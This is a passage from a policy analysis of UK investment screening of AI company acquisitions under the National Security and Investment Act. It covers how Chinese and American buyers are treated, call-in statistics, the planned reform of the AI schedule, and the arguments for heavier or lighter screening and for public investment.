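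In a September 2026 RUSI commentary, Spacie calls the system one of "cases, not countries". He accepts that China attracts disproportionate scrutiny, but notes that ministers also impose conditions on British and allied buyers when they find a risk. Clifford Chance also argues that the buyer's origin is not the deciding factor, noting that British-linked buyers account for the most notifications, call-ins and final orders.

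That last point is weak evidence, because British-linked buyers account for 72% of notifications and would probably lead the other counts under almost any system. Spacie's reading has better support elsewhere. Allied buyers receive real conditions, and among deals that officials have examined closely, Chinese-linked ones are no more likely than others to end in an order. *UK NSIA Regime 2024-2025 Trends*, a law firm's article published by Mondaq, also says that the ISU seems to be giving more weight to the target than to the buyer. The firm expects call-ins for deals involving critical infrastructure or services whatever the foreign buyer's nationality.

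Charles Russell Speechlys read the same statistics as evidence of "a materially heavier hand" towards buyers connected to certain countries, though they do not accuse officials of acting inconsistently. They advise Chinese buyers to approach the government early and allow for a long timetable, and say American buyers can be fairly relaxed.

FTDI is the closest case to a direct test, because ministers reviewed two buyers for the same 80.2% stake. They made the Chinese-backed owner sell, then in July 2026 approved Willow Vision's purchase, subject to conditions on payments, communication between the parties and FTDI's later activities. The company and the size of the stake had not changed, so the different outcomes must be mostly due to the buyer. But the first owner had backers with ties to the Chinese state, so we cannot tell from this case how ministers would have treated a Chinese buyer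 without such backers.

The two readings overlap, because judging each case on its merits will still produce a pattern by country. A law that obliges companies to assist the intelligence services applies to every company under it, so officials will find that same risk in one Chinese buyer after another. The record looks most like this kind of assessment, in which nationality matters a lot at first and less once officials know the details. About 14 Chinese-linked deals passed an in-depth review without conditions in 2025-26, so Chinese buyers are not banned. But a Chinese buyer of a British AI company can expect months of examination that an American buyer would probably avoid.

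The US government is more open about its preferences than the UK government. In a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Encourages Foreign Investment While Protecting National Security* (2025), it promised to put more administrative resources into helping investment from key partner countries and to restrict investment from adversaries such as China.

In November 2025 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee recommended a similar scheme for the UK. Paul, Weiss' *UK Parliament Calls for a New Approach to Economic Security* describes the proposal, which would accredit vetted investors from the UK and allied countries and give them faster reviews and a dedicated official for each case. The government fully accepted only four of the committee's 25 recommendations, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the official response, *Toward a new doctrine for economic security*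 (2026). BCLP's September 2026 account of the planned reforms does not mention a fast track.

### Is the United States still a safe ally?

Ministers would have to decide which countries belong on an accredited list, and the United States is no longer as easy a choice as it was. Spacie notes in the RUSI commentary that political concern about dependence on American technology and infrastructure has grown since President Trump's re-election. He expects that as ministers' idea of sovereignty changes, so will the companies they want to protect.

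The government's section 3 statement already says that ministers may consider whether a purchase creates a dependency that could lead to a security risk. In one of its examples, the buyer is a listed global telecoms company with a good record in the UK. The company is low-risk, but ministers might call in its next purchase because it already owns so much of the sector. By the same reasoning, a series of American purchases of British AI companies could become a concern even if each buyer were harmless. The government's worry about states that can compel companies to share data also applies beyond China, since US law lets the authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

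The two final orders with American links in 2025-26 were probably those on IonQ and Oxford Nanoscience. Both protect British access to quantum technology, so ministers were already treating dependence on an American owner as something to manage, though they have not treated the United States as a rival. The previous government rejected full "strategic autonomy" in favour of "agile interdependence" with the US, the EU and other partners, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of parliamentary evidence. That government also tried to attract more Chinese investment, and Spacie reports that officials worked to relax the risk thresholds in some less sensitive sectors.

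Conditions on an acquisition can only partly reduce dependence on an ally. Ministers can use a final order to make an American company keep a factory in Oxford and continue serving British customers, but not to stop the US government from restricting what that company exports or whom it supplies.

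## Should AI deals face heavier or lighter screening?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that ministers should be able to block a dangerous sale. They disagree about how many harmless AI companies should have to file so that officials see the dangerous deals, and about whether losing a capability to a friendly country is itself a danger.

### The case for lighter screening

For a young company, the main burden of a filing is the delay. Suppose a start-up covered by the AI schedule needs to raise money by selling an investor 26% of its shares. If the government takes the 2025-26 average time to accept the filing, clearance can take 41 working days, or about eight weeks. A start-up that is running out of cash may have to borrow in the meantime or take a worse offer. The investor can sometimes buy a stake of up to 25% first and file for the rest, but that means two transactions and more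 legal fees.

*New research* (2025), published by the financial services lobby group TheCityUK with the law firm Freshfields, calls the UK system comparatively predictable but says that it "casts a very wide net" compared with those of rival countries. *UK investment screening* (2026), from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, similarly says the evidence indicates that screening also captures low-risk activity and adds costs.

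When the previous government asked for views on the Act in late 2023, some respondents suggested removing AI used in farming and medical diagnosis from the filing requirement, according to the UK government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024). A quarter of respondents said they did not understand which activities required a filing.

Buyers also keep completing notifiable deals without approval. Officials recorded 39 cases between January 2022 and March 2024, and another 60 in the following year. The increase could mean that the definitions confuse people, or that officials have become better at finding offenders.

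### What the AI filings show

Between January 2022 and March 2024, officials reviewed 214 mandatory filings linked to AI, including requests to approve completed deals. They called in 11, or 5.1%, compared with 4.9% for all areas combined. The table shows the UK government's figures for AI and some other areas.

| Area | Filings reviewed | Call-ins | Call-in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced robotics | 46 | 7 | 15.2% |
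| Military and dual-use | 248 | 35 | 14.1% |
| Computing hardware | 74 | 8 | 10.8% |
| Artificial intelligence | 214 | 11 | 5.1% |
| Defence | 696 | 33 | 4.7% |
| Data infrastructure | 257 | 12 | 4.7% |
| All 17 areas | 1,471 | 72 | 4.9% |

AI is an ordinary category on these figures, with more call-ins per filing than defence and far fewer than robotics. But a deal can count under several categories, and only one of them may have prompted the call-in. The purchase of an AI firm that sells to the armed forces can count under both AI and defence, even if officials are worried only about the firm's defence contracts. Concerns about AI therefore caused at most 11 call-ins.

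The other 203 filings were not necessarily a waste, because officials have to see a deal before they can judge it. In defence, 95% of filings also lead to no further action, yet few people would exempt arms makers. Whether the AI filings were a waste depends on whether anyone could have known in advance which were harmless. The published figures do not show this, because they do not separate companies that build AI from companies that only use it.

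The evidence of delay is better for deals that officials called in. AI featured in 29% of the 35 final notifications in 2024-25, or about ten, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Most of these buyers were cleared without conditions after an in-depth review, though four of the 35 final notifications recorded withdrawals. Across all areas, the median time from receiving a filing to issuing a final notification was 74 working days, or about 15 weeks.

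Critics can call these ten cases false alarms, though officials can reply that they found no risk that justified an order and so let the deals proceed, as the Act requires. Ten long reviews in a year seriously affect the companies involved but have little effect on the AI industry as a whole. The case for lighter screening depends more on the many short delays and on the companies that file only because they cannot tell whether they have to.

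### How the government plans to change the AI schedule

Ministers have accepted part of this complaint. On 22 July 2025 they opened a 12-week consultation on the definitions of the listed areas. They published their decisions on 12 March 2026 in the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Of the 41 responses, 25 dealt with AI, more than with any other area.

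The July 2025 proposal would have narrowed the AI schedule by removing companies that use off-the-shelf AI in their internal processes. It would also have widened the schedule by adding companies whose development work produces technology that consumers cannot get, creates or improves AI capabilities, or speeds up computation.

That addition could close the gap that DeepMind's sale exposes. A laboratory working on general learning methods is improving AI's capabilities, whatever it later does with them, so a company like DeepMind in 2014 would probably have to file. If the wording survives, the reform will make screening lighter for users of AI but heavier for some of the most important developers.

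Many respondents welcomed the proposal, but some still found it too broad. The exemption covered consumer products, so it was of little help to a company that pays for a business version of the same software. In March 2026 the government therefore promised to exclude:

- everyday business use of AI products that are not sold to consumers;
- reliance on AI that a company licenses from another developer;
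- certain modifications and tests that companies make as part of routine deployment.

The schedule would then cover companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. The government also said it would reconsider which kinds of AI testing have a direct link to national security. Some respondents had suggested limiting the testing category to sensitive work, such as safety and security testing of the most advanced models.

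Much now depends on the word "modify", because many AI start-ups adapt a model that another company has trained. A recruitment firm that licenses a language model to summarise CVs should fall outside the schedule, while a firm that retrains an open model to recognise tanks in drone footage should fall inside it. A firm that retrains the same model on hospital letters is harder to place, because retraining changes the system but may still count as routine. The UK government's March press release, *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*, said that work on the precise definition was continuing.

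Some respondents wanted a simpler test under which only companies using more than a set amount of computing power would have to file. The government's response records the idea but does not accept or reject it. The threshold would be easy to check and would spare most start-ups from filing. However, it would quickly go out of date as developers learned to do more with less computing, and it would miss a small model built to guide a missile. Ministers refused a size threshold for data centres for a similar reason, saying it might exclude small but critical sites.

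Chip designers will not get the same relief. The government will move computing hardware into a new semiconductors area that covers more of processor design, and it refused requests to narrow that area. A company like Graphcore would still have to file. Critical minerals and water will also get their own areas, and the total number of areas will rise from 17 to 19 (McGrath and Freedman, 2026, in *Merger Control 2026*).

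The whole package may barely change the number of filings. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the consultation's official estimate ranged from about 35 more notifications a year to about 10 fewer. That is between a 2.6% rise and a 0.8% fall from the 1,324 notifications in 2025-26. The estimate covers both the additions and the cuts, and it predates the wider AI exclusions of March 2026, so AI filings may fall by more than it suggests. In *Trade tensions and supply chain resilience are reshaping FDI screening* (2026), Clifford Chance expects the clearer AI definition to reduce filings but still considers the system broad.

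In March the government said it would lay the regulations for these changes before Parliament later in 2026. In July the Cabinet Office repeated this and added a plan to exempt internal reorganisations. As of early December, ministers do not appear from the public record to have laid the regulations, so buyers should assume that the 2021 wording still applies.

### The case for heavier screening

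In his influential 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would lead governments to support national champions and block foreign takeovers. He questioned whether it was in the UK's interest for Google, an American company, to own a laboratory as important as DeepMind.

Hogarth called nationalism a dangerous path and hoped that countries would come to treat AI as a global public good. He later chaired the government taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

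Parliament passed the NSI Act three years after the essay, but the Act lets ministers intervene only on national security grounds. People who think this is not enough want different things, and someone can support one without the others.

### Screening more deals

Some respondents to the 2023 call for evidence wanted the government to add generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to the mandatory list. The government's specialists also thought some AI activities not on the list might present a risk, according to its 2024 review.

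Liam Byrne, who chaired a House of Commons sub-committee on the subject, feared that Britain could become a "back door" through which adversaries acquire capabilities that threaten Britain and its allies (UK Parliament, *Investment security screening 'not keeping pace' with economic threats*, 2024).

If the AI schedule were missing many risky deals, officials would probably have found some of them by other means. Between January 2022 and March 2024, they called in four AI-linked deals that the parties had notified voluntarily, and no AI-linked deals that had gone unnotified. Those four may not reveal a gap in the schedule, because most voluntary filings that led to a call-in concerned assets, which the mandatory rules do not cover.

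This is mildly reassuring, but officials cannot count deals they never heard about. A small AI laboratory can change hands without much press coverage, and ministers cannot call in a sale they do not know about. The case for more filings is therefore strongest for general-purpose developers, because there are few of them and a missed deal could matter a lot. The July 2025 proposal partly addresses this concern.

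### Losing a capability to an ally

People who share Hogarth's worry about DeepMind want ministers to treat the loss of sovereign capability as a security risk even when the buyer is friendly. More filings would not satisfy them, because officials could examine every American purchase and still clear it.

This view has gained support in Parliament. In 2026 MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. In its work on Chinese investment, the think tank Chatham House argues that foreign investment in a critical sector carries risks whatever its source, especially if it comes from a major power willing to use coercion.

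Ministers already accept a version of the argument. In March 2025 the minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that the Act "supports our economic sovereignty", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Investment in UK* (2025). The conditions on Oxford Nanoscience protected British access to its refrigerators. In the RUSI commentary, Spacie sees similar concerns in the orders on the radio maker Sepura and the gearbox maker David Brown Santasalo.

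Those companies make physical products, and ministers can order a factory to keep making them. AI companies are harder to preserve this way, because much of their value lies in their staff. In January 2026 Accenture, a consultancy based in Dublin and listed in New York, agreed to buy Faculty, a London AI company that had worked for the NHS and other public bodies. A minister worried about a sale like that could require the buyer to keep serving British public bodies, but no condition on the buyer could stop staff from resigning or moving to its other offices.

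Ministers would also need to know which capabilities they wanted to keep. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, urged them to decide which technologies Britain should develop itself and which it could safely buy from abroad (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*). RUSI (2025) interviewed 57 people who work on technology and national security. They said the government's ambitions for disruptive security technologies remained largely undefined.

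Without such a list, founders and investors could not predict which sales ministers would oppose. Investors back start-ups partly in the hope of selling them, often to an American company, and would pay less if that sale became doubtful. This is a small worry under the present test because ministers make so few orders. But a test that counted any loss of capability to an ally could deter the investment that British AI companies need to stay independent.

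### Opening decisions to scrutiny

Other critics care more about whether anyone can check ministers' decisions than about how many deals ministers stop. In 2021, while Parliament was debating the bill, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee wanted the law to give more guidance on what national security meant, but ministers preferred to leave the term undefined.

Byrne complained in 2024 that MPs could not assure the House of Commons that screening decisions were sound, because ministers had no legal power to share the information needed to check them. He said this risked "making a nonsense of parliamentary oversight".

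People who want more foreign investment make much the same demand. The Tony Blair Institute's *Transparency, Accountability, Predictability* argues that Britain must stay open to investors, and calls for taking politics out of sensitive decisions and making the system more accountable. An investor who understood why ministers had blocked one deal could avoid proposing another like it.

A few MPs could read the screening files in private. Publishing the files in full would be a mistake, because a detailed account of why a technology is dangerous could help people who would misuse it, and companies would hesitate to give officials their commercial secrets. The MPs could judge, for example, how closely officials had examined SoftBank before it bought Graphcore, which outsiders still cannot tell. Of the demands for tougher oversight, this one would burden companies the least, because it would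 add no filings or delays.

### Public investment

Some people who worry about British AI think ownership rules are the wrong place to start. Blocking a sale does not give the company the money it was seeking, as Graphcore's case shows. Chatham House argues that the government should pair restrictions on foreign investment with more support for sovereign capability.

The government published a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan in 2026, with £750 million of it for a national supercomputer and domestic chip capabilities, according to SC Media UK. Koopman reports that the Council for Science and Technology asked ministers to put one official in charge of coordinating investment decisions, test British models in healthcare and national security, and consider an open-source British model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute.

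£1.1 billion is not much by the industry's standards. DeepMind alone lost about £477 million in 2019, when AI research was far cheaper. The plan may help chip designers and smaller specialist developers, but it could not pay for a British rival to the largest American laboratories.

Public investment could also give the government some of the control that screening provides. When the government invests in a company, it can ask for the right to veto a sale, and it would not then have to prove a security risk under the Act. Private investors would probably demand better terms in return for accepting the veto.

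### Regulating AI companies whoever owns them

Ownership matters less if the government can inspect an AI company and make it test its models, regardless of where the owners live. Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the state could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own systems. He promised to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services.

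A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to the bill, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article for UnHerd, Smith (2026) says the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier, even if it was based abroad. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused.

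Smith objects that the government introduced such wide powers late in the bill's passage, leaving little time for debate. She also fears that developers will respond by releasing models later in Britain or not at all. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Those figures predate the clause, so they don't measure how many more releases it would delay or prevent.

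Regulation of this kind deals with a danger that screening mostly misses, because an AI system can fail or help an attacker even if its developer's ownership has never changed. It does much less to reduce dependence on foreign technology. When peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, one response was that the powers would solve only half the problem, because British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). None of the powers that Smith describes would oblige a foreign developer to keep supplying the UK. Ministers can impose that duty through a final order, but only when someone is buying a company or asset that the Act covers.
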